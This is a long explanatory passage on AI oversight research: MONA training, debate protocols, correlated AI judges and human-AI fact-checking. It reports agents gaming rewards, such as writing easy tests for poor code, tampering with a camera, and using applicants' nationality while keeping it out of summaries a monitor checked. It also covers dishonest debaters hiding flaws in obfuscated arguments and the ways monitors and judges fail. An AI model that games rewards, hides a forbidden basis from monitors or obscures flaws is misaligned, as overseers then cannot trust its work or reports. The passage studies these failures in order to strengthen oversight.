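In the first setting, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that was scored on those tests. Another model rated the tests for correctness but was not told to check how much they covered. Under ordinary training, the agent learned to write correct but undemanding tests, followed by poor code that passed them. It got a higher measured score than the MONA agent but did worse on good tests that the researchers had held back. The test rating had a tenth of the weight of the code score, so a small gain in the code score could outweigh a large drop in the test rating.

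Filan asked why MONA avoided the easy tests, since a rater that rewarded only correctness would give them full marks. Lindner replied that the rater probably also favoured more comprehensive tests, although it wasn't instructed to. The team had not run the experiment with a rater that rewarded only correctness. If the rater scores a good first step and a bad one equally, MONA gives the model no incentive to choose the good one.

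In the second setting, a model summarised a loan application and then decided on the loan from the summary alone, while a monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality. In the invented data, nationality predicted the right decision every time and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, in a blog post also called *MONA*, report that ordinary training scored nearly perfectly and MONA about 70%. An agent could score nearly perfectly only by using nationality, yet the monitor hardly ever penalised the ordinary agent. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the ordinary agent's performance dropped sharply, while the MONA agent's did not.

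In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so the model earned reward for using nationality in the summary. The ordinary agent still relied on nationality without mentioning it. Reversing the standard for the first step had no visible effect on the outcome, as we would expect if the judge had no control over it. Farquhar and colleagues suspect that the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training began. If so, the monitor may have had little influence to begin with.

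In the third setting, Camera Dropbox, an agent on a small grid is meant to push one box into a hole while a camera watches. The agent can earn extra reward by interfering with the camera. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) confirmed the original contrast from the released data and added a pilot in which a learned model gave the approval.

| Training | Intended behaviour | Reward hacking |
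|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.7% | 91.5% |
| MONA, exact approval | 99.9% | 0% |
| MONA, learned approval (best pilot run) | 11.9% | 0% |

The exact approval was calculated from a policy that already behaved as intended, which no overseer of a hard task would have. Heath's version used the difference between the estimated probability that a step belonged to intended behaviour and the estimated probability that it belonged to reward hacking. The zero in the last row is weak evidence of safety. That run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most of the pilot's settings had only one run. The agent also failed at the task about 88% of the time, and Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack.

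### When approval lets results back in

MONA needs approval to rest on how good an action seems in advance. In the loan setting, Farquhar and colleagues instead had a frozen model, one no longer learning, make the decision from each summary, and they used its score as the approval. The agent soon learned to write summaries that led the frozen model to use nationality.

An overseer can cause the same problem by asking for better forecasts. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an overseer who uses a prediction market to decide how much to approve of a summary. Traders might notice that the summary reveals nationality, correctly predict a high score and bet on it. The overseer would see a favourable price and approve, without learning why the price was favourable.

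A single person can make this mistake too. Filan, building on an objection by Richard Ngo, considers overseers with different amounts of foresight. One who doesn't foresee that a plan will lead to a high score won't reward it for that. One who foresees both the score and the improper way of getting it will reject the plan. The problem arises when an overseer can predict the high score but not how the plan will achieve it. Lindner accepted the point but expected the other two cases to be more common. Nobody has measured how often each occurs. An AI helper that predicts results without explaining them could put a judge in this position. The judge's forecasts would be more accurate, but the approval would be less the judge's own.

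Removing the incentive does not guarantee good behaviour. A model may have picked up goals elsewhere and pursue them over many steps, even though training never rewarded this. A harmful plan may also happen to look best to the overseer at every step.

### The cost in performance

A MONA agent will almost always earn less measured reward than an ordinary one, because it doesn't optimise the total. In the loan setting, this meant giving up about thirty points that nobody wanted it to have. But when the reward correctly measures what people want, earning less of it means doing the task less well. In the second game of their 2016 match, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol, move 37, that top players at first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have struggled to learn it, since people couldn't have foreseen its value.

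Filan, who follows computer Go, was less sure. Commentators found the move strange but soon took it seriously, and looking ten moves ahead is often enough to justify a surprising opening. He suggested training a Go program on a strong amateur's approval to see how far it could surpass the amateur. Lindner liked the proposal and thought this kind of training might reach a significantly superhuman level if the reward signal were good, because people are much better at evaluating moves than at inventing brilliant ones.

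On school mathematics, treating each step as a separate episode made little difference to the error rate. One of Uesato and colleagues' methods already did this, so later rewards did not affect earlier steps. Its final answers were wrong 12.9% of the time, against 12.7% for a comparable method that scored whole solutions. Results could be quite different on tasks that take days and need unfamiliar strategies. Lindner said in 2025 that his team had hoped to produce a realistic demonstration but had not managed to, and Heath's pilot does not provide one either. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time.

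The loss in performance also depends on how much work counts as one step. Lindner gives the example of letting an agent work for an hour and then judging its approach, instead of waiting a day for the result. A longer step gives the agent more room to find good strategies, but also more room to hack the reward within the step, where MONA offers no protection. In Camera Dropbox, letting the agent optimise over more steps tended to improve its performance and also made reward hacking more likely. Farquhar and colleagues advise using the largest step that the overseer can evaluate accurately, so better amplified oversight could make longer steps safe.

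### What the overseer has to choose

An overseer has to decide whether to trust the measure of results or their own foresight. Rewarding results makes sense when software can check them and the AI system can't influence the check, as with a formal mathematical proof. The case for rewarding only steps is stronger when the system helps to produce its own score, as in the clinic. If the two rewards are added together, the reward for results can again outweigh the judge's mark.

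When later rewards outweigh the judge's approval, the measured score keeps rising while a separate measure not used in training stays flat or falls. The marks for individual steps may look fine throughout. A developer can also change a fact that should not matter, as the researchers did with nationality, and check whether the decision changes.

When the judge poorly predicts where steps will lead, the steps earn high marks but the finished work is poor, and the same mistake recurs across runs. Some mistakes are easy to fix. If the judge carelessly approves a click on a restaurant's menu when the task is to book a table, the next screen shows the error and the judge can approve going back. In the discussion below the blog post, one of the researchers recommends showing the judge this immediate consequence. The judge will learn of harm that appears months later only if someone has the job of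 reporting it.

The judge then has to work out which step caused the harm and why, and rate such steps lower in the next round of training. If the judge instead approves whatever scored well last time, they are rewarding results again.

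## Check how separate verdicts are combined

Even after a judge has approved every step of a long piece of work, some rule still has to combine those verdicts into one result. That rule affects how often the result is right and how much any judge can change it.

The simplest rule is a majority vote. Suppose three judges answer the same yes-or-no question. Each is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, so one judge's error tells you nothing about the others'. The majority is right if all three judges are right or if exactly two are:

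0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972

Nine judges can also be split into three panels of three, with the majority of the panels deciding the result. Each panel is right 97.2% of the time, and the same formula with 0.972 in place of 0.9 gives 99.8% for the final result.

In this arrangement, one judge's verdict rarely affects the result. It affects the panel's decision only if the other two members disagree, which happens 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). The panel's decision affects the result only if the other two panels disagree, which happens 5.4% of the time (2 × 0.972 × 0.028). Both happen in about 1% of cases.

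| Judges | Result is right | Reversing one verdict changes the result | Reversing every verdict changes the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Three | 97.2% | 18% | 100% |
| Nine, in panels | 99.8% | 1% | 100% |

The nine judges have lost individual influence but kept collective control. If their employer tells all of them to stop accepting clauses that let a supplier raise prices without notice, the system will reject those clauses almost every time. If only one judge starts objecting to them, almost nothing changes. A developer who measures control therefore has to specify whose standard is changing. Collective control matters for introducing a new policy, while individual influence matters when one judge has noticed a fault that the other eight missed.

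The panels can also let a minority decide the result. If two judges on one panel and two on another agree, those four can outweigh the other five, though they would lose a single vote of all nine. Someone who judges nothing can therefore affect the outcome by choosing which judges sit on which panel.

### Judges who make the same mistakes

The 99.8% figure depends on the judges making independent mistakes, and AI judges often don't. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine language models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the one most of 100 human annotators chose. Each model was wrong on 28% to 36% of the pairs. If their errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. It was right 72.0% of the time, compared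 with 71.8% for the best single model.

Kohli estimates how many independent votes a panel is worth with a standard formula from survey statistics:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. Kohli measured φ at 0.391, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, adding models would never raise the figure above 2.6 (1 ÷ 0.391). All nine were wrong on 51 of the pairs, but independent errors would have produced less than one such case. Giving more weight to the better judges hardly helped. The established methods closed at most 11% of the gap, even with access to the correct answers.

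The models date from 2024 and 2025. Human readers disagree about some of the sentence pairs, so the majority label is a rough ground truth. But Kohli found nearly the same number of effective votes on a different task, choosing the better of two replies.

Shared mistakes also affect who has collective control. If nine models learned the same fault from similar training data, the fault determines the result just as a standard given to all nine would, even though nobody chose it. Correcting one model would not change the majority verdict.

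### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

A majority can be right despite a few wrong verdicts, but one false step in a chain of reasoning can make the conclusion wrong. Suppose an argument has q steps, exactly one is false, and nobody can tell which. A judge who accepts every step is right about all but one, so the judge's accuracy on the steps is 1 − 1/q.

| Steps (q) | Accuracy on the steps | Accuracy on the conclusion | Chance that ten random checks find the flaw |
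|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 0% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 0% | 1% |

Making the argument ten times longer raises the measured quality of supervision, even though the conclusion is still wrong and the flaw becomes harder to find.

Barnes and Christiano (2020) reported in *Debate update* that this happens in practice. In their debates about physics problems, with human debaters and human judges, a dishonest debater could often produce an "obfuscated argument", which contains a fatal error that is very hard to locate. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which step is at fault, so the honest debater can only reply that each step has a small chance of being false.

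For example, a quick test can show that a large number is not prime without revealing its factors. Suppose a debater claims that the number is prime, and supports this by dividing the possible factors into ranges and claiming that each range is empty. The opponent knows from the test that at least one of these claims is false, but would have to find a factor to say which, and no known method can do that efficiently for large numbers. Barnes and Christiano did not think this argument would fool a judge, because it looks so different from the honest one. In the physics debates, however, they could not find a way to tell such arguments from honest ones.

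True conclusions sometimes need long arguments with many essential steps, so rejecting all such arguments would be a poor solution. But a dishonest opponent can respond to an honest one by saying that there must be a flaw somewhere. Every step the judge checks will be right, but that looks almost the same as a dishonest argument, where nearly every step is right. To favour the honest side on a single claim, the judges in the physics debates often needed to be at least 99% confident, which Barnes and Christiano considered probably unreasonable. An expert may know from long experience with similar problems that the steps are sound, but can't pass that experience on to a judge in a debate.

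Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument only if checking its steps at random would reveal any flaw it had. The argument must either be short or be so well supported that it would take many flaws to overturn it. They believe many important decisions have no such argument behind them. They expect the same difficulty in iterated amplification, where H might split a question into subquestions that M can't answer. Nobody could reliably tell the resulting tree of answers from a good one without working through all of it.

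One way to avoid the problem is to write out the whole argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) describes a protocol in which one debater writes down every step, the other points to a step it claims is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. This single verdict decides the debate. But the full argument, in steps that a person can follow, may be far too long to write. If the first debater writes out only the parts that the second one disputes, the problem returns, because the second debater may not know which part to dispute.

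### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, remove the need to find the flaw. Their protocol, first published in 2025, has a prover, Alice, who defends an answer, and an estimator, Bob, who says how likely her claims are to be true. It runs as follows:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question. Bob gives the probability that the correct answer is yes. A random draw then produces "yes" with that probability, and Alice earns a small reward if the draw matches her answer.
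2. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into q subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. A random draw from Bob's probabilities marks each subclaim true or false, and a rule that everyone agreed on beforehand turns these marks into an answer to the larger claim. If this answer differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction Alice named, she gains the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she loses it. Bob's reward is always the opposite of hers.
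5. Alice picks one subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for that subclaim with higher stakes.
6. At the lowest level, a human judge decides whether the remaining claim is true, and this verdict takes the place of the random draw.

Suppose Bob gave the last claim a probability of 0.8 and Alice said this was too high. Alice gains 0.8 if the judge finds the claim false and loses 0.2 if the judge finds it true.

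The argument with 100 steps shows why hiding a flaw no longer helps. Bob doesn't know which step is false, but he can say that each is 99% likely to be true and that exactly one is false. Every random draw from these probabilities contains one false step, so the conclusion always comes out false, as Bob predicted. The step Alice pursues will almost certainly be true, and Bob's 99% will be wrong by only one percentage point, so she gains almost nothing. If Bob had treated the steps as independent, he would have given the false conclusion a 37% chance of being true (0.99¹⁰⁰).

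An honest Alice must also be able to win when Bob lies. If Bob misstates the probability of the main claim, he must eventually either switch to the truth, which makes his estimates inconsistent, or face the judge's verdict at the bottom level. The stakes rise at each level so that Alice then gains more than she lost earlier.

### What the proof assumes and guarantees

The main assumption is that an honest Alice can find a stable argument, one whose conclusion isn't too sensitive to errors in any of its parts. Suppose each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε. The argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion is then wrong with probability at most ρε, even if the errors happen together.

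Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies support. To overturn the majority, a quarter of the supporting studies, or one sixth of all studies, would have to be wrong. If each supporting study has a one in four chance of being wrong, then in the worst case a quarter of them are wrong every time, which makes the majority wrong every time. So ρ is 4. In a chain of 100 steps that must all be true, a 1% chance of error in each step can make the conclusion always wrong, so ρ is 100.

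Alice must also know the right answer to every subclaim in her honest argument. Bob must know roughly what Alice knows, which is plausible if they are copies of the same model, and he must be able to adapt to her strategy. The proof treats the judge's verdict on the last claim as correct.

Under these assumptions, an honest Alice earns an average reward of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ whatever Bob does, where d is the number of times a claim is split. If Alice sometimes lies, Bob has a strategy that limits her average reward to roughly that amount multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly. Alice therefore does best by answering correctly. But if ρ is 4 and a claim is split three times, the honest reward is only 1/256, or about 0.004, so training has to detect a small difference in reward over many debates.

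The guarantee covers Alice's average over many questions, not her answer to any particular one. The limit on the size of Bob's calculation contains the factor 2³ᵠ, which is about a billion for ten subclaims, so Alice can split a claim into only a few parts at a time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a suitable Bob exists by describing a procedure that would construct him, but nobody can run it because it needs the true answers. The proof doesn't establish whether ordinary training would find him. Their 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which had defined stability differently.

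In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train models to play the prover and the estimator on reading-comprehension questions. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, the prover's average reward stayed mostly negative, and the prover's subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support. Guan and Hou attribute these results to a mismatch between the incentives and the way models learn. But their largest model had eight billion parameters, which is very small by current standards, and the provers barely changed during training. They also did not test obfuscated arguments. The experiment shows that the protocol can be hard to learn, but it provides little evidence about how the protocol would work with models capable of playing both roles.

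### True arguments that lose

Bob can defeat any argument that would collapse if a few unknown parts were wrong, even if the argument is true. Barnes made this point in the discussion below *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a plain-language account of the work by Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025). The mathematics impressed her, but she did not think it should change people's minds much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. The original problem was to distinguish honest but fragile arguments from dishonest ones, and a protocol that rejects both does not do this. Irving agreed. Nobody knows how many important questions have stable arguments.

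*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes the protocol as safe for every question but useful only for those with stable arguments, since the others get no answer. That description is fair if giving no answer does no harm, but a warning can also rest on a fragile argument. If an engineer's case for grounding an aircraft depends on twelve measurements all being right, the aircraft may fly because the protocol gives no answer.

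*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice splits her claim into subclaims. Bob then either shows that the split is too sensitive to small errors, in which case Alice loses at once, or chooses a subclaim to examine. Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 published papers support a claim, when fewer than half do. She must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66, so Bob has about a one in four chance of picking one of those at random. If Alice says that 50 of the 99 support it, being wrong about a single paper would be enough to overturn the majority, and Bob's chance of picking that paper could be as low as one in 50. Alice loses that debate because her split is too sensitive, even if all 50 papers do support the claim.

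This protocol's guarantee is stronger because it holds for each question separately and honesty is each debater's best strategy, whatever the other does. Bob may need many debates to catch a lie, though. With ρ at 4 and three rounds of splitting, he catches one in at least 1 in 64 debates on average, so about 300 debates would give him a 99% chance of doing so at least once. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it uses people only as a source of answers, without assuming anything about how they reach them. Handling fragile but true claims better would therefore require some knowledge of how human judgement works.

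The judge's loss of influence is easy to overlook. With the 50 papers, the judge might have given 50 correct verdicts without affecting the result, because the agreed limit on sensitivity decided it. Whoever sets ρ decides how much support a true claim needs before the judge's opinion of it can count.

### Allowing for human error

These protocols assume the human verdict at the bottom is correct, but people make systematic mistakes. In the discussion of prover-estimator debate, Charlie Steiner asked what would happen if people always rated negative-sounding claims as improbable. Irving replied that such a bias could spoil the result even if people could examine every branch of the argument without needing a debate to save time.

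Irving proposed a partial remedy in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), a post for UK AISI. He assumes that people are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. Bob may choose a set of questions R and replace the human answers to them with anything he likes, as long as the set is small enough:

P(x is in R) ≤ ε, for a question x drawn from a distribution μ

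If people are wrong on at most ε of the questions, Bob can correct every mistake that would have helped Alice. He can also replace correct answers, so Alice needs an argument that would still hold if she lost any set of answers up to that size. If both sides have unlimited computing power, she wins exactly when she has such an argument.

Bob can't list every question he would overrule, so Irving suggested freezing a copy of Bob at the start and asking it about each question as it comes up. Testing the frozen copy on random questions from μ would show whether it stays within its limit. But the copy would have to work out a great deal in advance, and Irving did not know how to avoid this.

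The measured error rate can depend heavily on whether μ describes the questions people ordinarily answer or the questions trained debaters put to the judge. Suppose a contract reviewer is wrong on 1% of ordinary questions. Debaters rewarded for winning may learn to end their arguments on the kind of question the reviewer gets wrong. If 60% of the questions that reach the reviewer come from that 1%, 60% of the verdicts are wrong, even though the reviewer is no worse at ordinary questions. In general, if debate makes no question more than C times as common as it ordinarily is, the error rate can rise from ε to as much as Cε, with C = 60 in this example.

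A developer should therefore measure human errors on the questions that the debaters steer to the judge. The developer can easily record these questions, but finding the right answers is harder. One commenter asked how anybody could check ε when many of the questions have no known answer. A reply suggested paying larger teams of experts to spend more time on a sample, which would give some idea of how often the ordinary judge is wrong. The developer would have to repeat the measurement during training, since the debaters may move to other questions. The reply also suggested raising ε until the system stops making useful progress and then lowering it a little. That would show roughly how large ε can be while the system still makes useful progress, but not whether that allowance covers the mistakes people make.

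Irving does not discuss what the allowance does to correct verdicts, but his rule implies that it can discard them. Suppose that clauses about price rises make up 0.2% of all the questions in μ, and that ε is 1%. Bob can replace every human answer about price rises and still have most of his allowance left. If Alice claims that a contract treats customers fairly, and her argument needs even one favourable answer about price rises, she loses. She loses whether the reviewer would have applied a strict standard to those clauses or a lenient one. For two standards s and s′ that differ only on price rises, the outcome is the same:

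control(s, s′) = 0

The reviewer may be right about every such clause and still have no control over this result. The protocol can't distinguish an answer that Bob replaced because it was wrong from one that he replaced because it was inconvenient. Broad standards are safer, since Bob can't overrule a reviewer on more than 1% of all questions. The reviewer loses control on narrow subjects, where they may be the only person who knows anything.

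A developer could reduce this problem by setting a separate allowance for each subject. If μ contained 2,000 questions about price rises, Bob could then replace only 20 of them. But the developer would have to decide how to divide the questions into subjects and measure human errors for each one, and both steps would affect who wins.

### Ten findings or one

Verdicts can also mislead even when every one of them is correct. Suppose a company starts from even odds that a new model is safe to release, and ten research papers each report a finding that doubles those odds. The odds rise to 1,024 (2¹⁰) to 1 if the findings are independent, but only to 2 to 1 if all ten papers repeat the same finding.

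| Separate findings among the ten papers | Odds that the model is safe | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 to 1 | 99.9% |
| 5 | 32 to 1 | 97% |
| 2 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 67% |

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case, without these figures. It considers a plan in which AI agents do a growing share of the research on whether the next generation of AI is safe. The agents write ten papers that all assume the same theory of how AI agents behave. The overall assessment can be badly overconfident even if each paper is correct and states its uncertainty properly.

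Rejecting one of the ten papers in the table lowers the odds from 1,024 to 512, while noticing that all ten repeat one finding lowers them to 2. Whoever judges the overlap therefore has far more control over the release than someone who judges a single paper, but none of the ten reviewers is asked to check for overlap.

Papers can share weaknesses because the same model wrote them, the same people with the same biases reviewed them, or they use the same methods. Some of these connections are obvious, and others are hard to find. Comparing papers two at a time could miss a connection that only shows up when three or more are considered together. For example, tossing two fair coins produces three facts: whether the first lands heads, whether the second does, and whether they match. Any two of these facts are independent of each other, but together they determine the third. Connections can also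 appear suddenly. If several papers assume that models lack some ability and the next model has it, they all fail at once.

Bowkis and colleagues expect this to be worse when AI systems do the research, since there will be more papers and the agents writing them will be more alike. They argue for this but don't measure it. Kohli's panel offers some support, although it labelled sentences instead of doing research. Its members came from seven model families, and copies of a single model would probably share even more mistakes.

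According to Bowkis and colleagues, existing oversight protocols don't deal with this satisfactorily, because they assume that combining the answers to subquestions is straightforward. Prover-estimator debate partly addresses the problem, since its definition of stability allows for errors that happen together. Suppose again that 66 of 99 papers support a claim, and that each of the 66 has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that 17 or more are wrong, which would overturn the majority, is only about 0.02%. If the errors always come in groups of 17, the chance is 39%. Stability protects against the second case, which is why it requires so much spare evidence.

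But the protocol relies on an agreed rule for what the subclaims prove, and writing a good rule requires knowing whether the subclaims overlap. Brown-Cohen and Irving showed that stable arguments exist when a conclusion has enough independent evidence. They left open whether a person shown three pieces of evidence could tell if the pieces were independent.

Researchers have suggested several remedies:

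- **Rely on fewer papers.** An agent could select the few that matter most, which leaves fewer connections to worry about. Bowkis and colleagues point out that people would then have to trust the agent's selection.
- **Condense the research.** Bowkis and colleagues suggest that an agent could write a small number of new papers containing what the whole collection has taught. A second agent would try to predict the collection's conclusions from the new papers alone, and its success would be the score. People would have less to read. But if the whole collection rests on a false assumption, a summary that repeats the assumption would score well.
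- **Map the connections.** Specialists in safety cases already draw networks that show which pieces of evidence depend on which. The map can contain only connections that somebody has thought of, and it takes more work as the number of papers grows.
- **Use judges that differ more.** Kohli recommends models that reason in different ways, not just more models. A judge chosen for being different may also be worse. On one of Kohli's other sets of sentences, the best single model was right 84.2% of the time and the panel of nine 77.7%.

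Bowkis and colleagues also want to test how well agents combine related evidence when the answer is already known, for example by having them predict sets of connected events. A developer can already run a simpler check by listing the assumptions behind each finding, supposing that one of them is false, and recalculating the odds without the findings that depend on it. If the odds fall from 1,024:1 to even, all ten findings depend on that assumption and should not be counted as ten separate reasons for confidence. People who did not work on the research should help write the list, because the researchers are likely to leave out assumptions they all share.

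## Check which cases reach the human and what the AI helper adds

Everything so far assumes that the judge sees the case. In many systems, an AI rater looks first and settles most cases itself. People judge only the rest, often with an AI helper. The routing rule, which divides cases between the AI rater and people, limits how many outcomes people can decide. The helper can affect whether the verdicts people do give are their own.

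Jain and colleagues examined both effects in the fact-checking study mentioned earlier.

### Sending people the uncertain cases

Each case was one sentence from an answer that Google's chatbot had given a real user in late 2023 or early 2024, and raters had to decide whether it was accurate. Three people specially trained in fact-checking had already labelled every sentence, and their majority label served as ground truth. The human raters were 475 online workers without that training. The 80.6% accuracy given earlier is for their majority vote, which combined an average of five or six ratings per sentence.

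The AI rater was a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, explained what they implied about each claim and gave a rating. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, threw out badly formatted runs and took the majority rating, which was right 87.7% of the time. They used the share of runs that agreed with the majority as a measure of confidence.

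For 280 sentences, 62% or fewer of the runs agreed. The AI rater was right on only 60.5% of these, while the human majority was right on 71.3%. Sending only these sentences to people produced the overall accuracy of 89.3% already mentioned. When people could also see evidence the AI had found, their majority was right on 84.5% of the 280, and overall accuracy rose to 91.3%.

The table shows roughly how many mistakes each arrangement makes. The counts are calculated from the paper's percentages, so some may be off by one or two because of rounding.

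| Who decides | Mistakes on the 1,638 confident cases | Mistakes on the 280 uncertain cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 292 | 80 | 372 |
| AI rater alone | 125 | 111 | 236 |
| AI rater, with people on uncertain cases | 125 | 80 | 205 |
| The same, with evidence | 125 | 43 | 168 |
| The same, if people were never wrong | 125 | 0 | 125 |

More than half of the AI rater's mistakes, about 125 of 236, are on sentences that no person sees. Even perfect human raters could therefore raise accuracy only to about 93.5% (1,793 ÷ 1,918). The confidence measure is based on how much the AI's answers vary from run to run, so a mistake it makes every time gets high confidence.

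People now decide 14.6% of the labels (280 ÷ 1,918). Suppose the developer wants to start accepting claims that reputable sources dispute. Jain and colleagues counted such claims as inaccurate. If 200 sentences depend on this rule, and the AI's confidence is unrelated to whether a sentence depends on it, about 29 will reach a person who can apply the new rule. If the AI rater confidently applies the old rule to all 200, none will reach a person.

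Giving people all the cases back would be a poor way to restore their control, because on the confident cases they made 292 mistakes and the AI made 125. (The paper's appendix gives the human majority an accuracy of 84.7% instead of 80.6%, which would reduce their mistakes to about 213.) The developer could instead set the threshold at 0.75, which would let people decide 611 sentences, almost a third of the total. The system would still be about as accurate as the AI rater alone, since the combination beat the AI rater at a range of thresholds below 0.74. The threshold of 0.62 was among the best on these same sentences, so its advantage may be smaller on new ones.

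Counting labels also understates human influence. People wrote the worked examples that the AI rater learned from, and trained raters supplied the labels used to find its mistakes. Jain and colleagues expect people to keep training and testing AI raters even if those raters eventually supply all the feedback for other models. If the people who wrote the worked examples adopted the new rule about disputed claims and the developer retrained the rater, the rule could affect all 1,918 labels.

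But that control belongs to the people who write the examples, and it takes effect only after retraining. An online worker who notices that the AI rater has misunderstood a subject can correct only the sentences on that subject that happen to reach them.

### Which kinds of help led people astray

Over-reliance usually means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong, which is how *Show me the evidence* (2026) defines it. Jain and colleagues used a stricter test by checking whether, when the AI was wrong, people did worse with its help than without it.

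Ten groups, averaging 72 people each, rated 280 uncertain sentences. One group had no help, and the others saw different parts of the AI rater's work. Individuals without help were right 67.3% of the time, while those who saw the search results and selected quotations were right 73.3% of the time. No other kind of help produced a statistically significant improvement.

When the AI was right, adding its reasoning and verdicts gave the best results, and people reached 86% accuracy. When it was wrong, they did significantly worse than people without help. A verdict with a confidence score also caused over-reliance, but the drop in accuracy with a verdict alone was not statistically significant. The AI was wrong on about 40% of these sentences, so the harm largely cancelled out the benefit.

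Showing people only the evidence avoided this. It raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI was right, and left it about the same when the AI was wrong (64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help). A quotation can be useful even if the AI drew the wrong conclusion from it. Because people had to draw their own conclusions, they could apply their own standard to the evidence, though the AI had still chosen which evidence they saw first.

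One group saw two versions of the AI's work arguing for opposite verdicts, as in a one-round debate. They did not over-rely on the AI, but they did no better than people without help, even when the AI was right. They had twice as much text to read as any other group and may have ignored much of it. Jain and colleagues also offered some raters double pay for being right at least 80% of the time, but those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still over-relied on them.

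*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found a similar imbalance on 122 questions where an AI system had low confidence. Showing people the AI's two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points when the AI was right and by 5.3 points, which could be chance, when it was wrong. The study treats this as a sign of over-reliance, but it would not count as over-reliance under Jain and colleagues' test, because people did no worse than they would have alone.

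The AI's help was less useful to raters with more practice. In a later round of Jain and colleagues' study, many raters had done similar work before, and individuals without help were right on 74.1% of the uncertain sentences. Showing them evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing them everything, including the AI's verdicts and confidence, lowered accuracy to 70.0%. Following an AI that is right 60% of the time does more harm to a rater who is right 74% of the time than to a less accurate one.

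Practice may also explain part of the difference between the 89.3% and the 91.3%. The 89.3% came from the first round, whereas people from earlier rounds could take part in the experiment with evidence. In the later round, when both groups came from the more experienced pool, the combined system reached 90.3% without evidence and 90.5% with it.

### When recommendations help

Other work suggests that an AI helper can safely recommend a verdict if people can easily check it. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), earlier research found that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the task alone.

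When a defendant in an American debt case doesn't respond, the court may rule for the creditor by default, but it must first check that the paperwork meets the law's requirements. Attorneys at the Los Angeles court spend an average of four minutes on each case. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 cases the court had approved and found that 4% had defects serious enough to have prevented any judgment. They then built an assistant that recommends whether to mark each requirement as met and highlights the supporting lines or tables in the original documents.

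In a controlled study with 66 law students, those who used the assistant were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster. The biggest gains came on requirements that meant searching many pages. A student who doubts whether a file contains a signed declaration can look at the highlighted signature, which is much easier than deciding whether a web page settles a disputed fact. The assistant also covered ordinary cases, while the ten groups that Jain and colleagues compared rated only sentences the AI rater was less confident about.

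The court's staff and judges keep the final decision, but the assistant works from a fixed list of seven requirements. Several judges are considering a stricter reading of the hearsay rules. If they adopt it, the assistant will keep looking for defects under the old reading until somebody updates it. *Trusting the Tool* distinguishes following bad advice from missing a problem that the helper didn't flag. The second mistake is the danger here, because a busy attorney might apply the new reading only where the assistant has raised a doubt. Worledge and colleagues acknowledge that software can slow legal change and call this an open problem.

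### Judges who summarise the critic

A critic helps differently, by looking for faults in an answer it didn't write rather than recommending a verdict with supporting evidence. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether a critic helps a weaker model judge a stronger one. The stronger model wrote a program or solved a logic puzzle. A second copy of it, acting as critic, agreed or disagreed with the answer and gave reasons. The judge then decided whether the answer was correct. Hidden tests or known solutions provided the ground truth.

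For comparison, the judge also heard the stronger model defend its answer without a critic, an arrangement called consultancy. The score was macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies right and wrong answers, so a judge who approves everything scores poorly even if most answers are right.

| Stronger model and judge | Change in score with a critic (points) | Judge checked, without a critic | Judge checked, with a critic |
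|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

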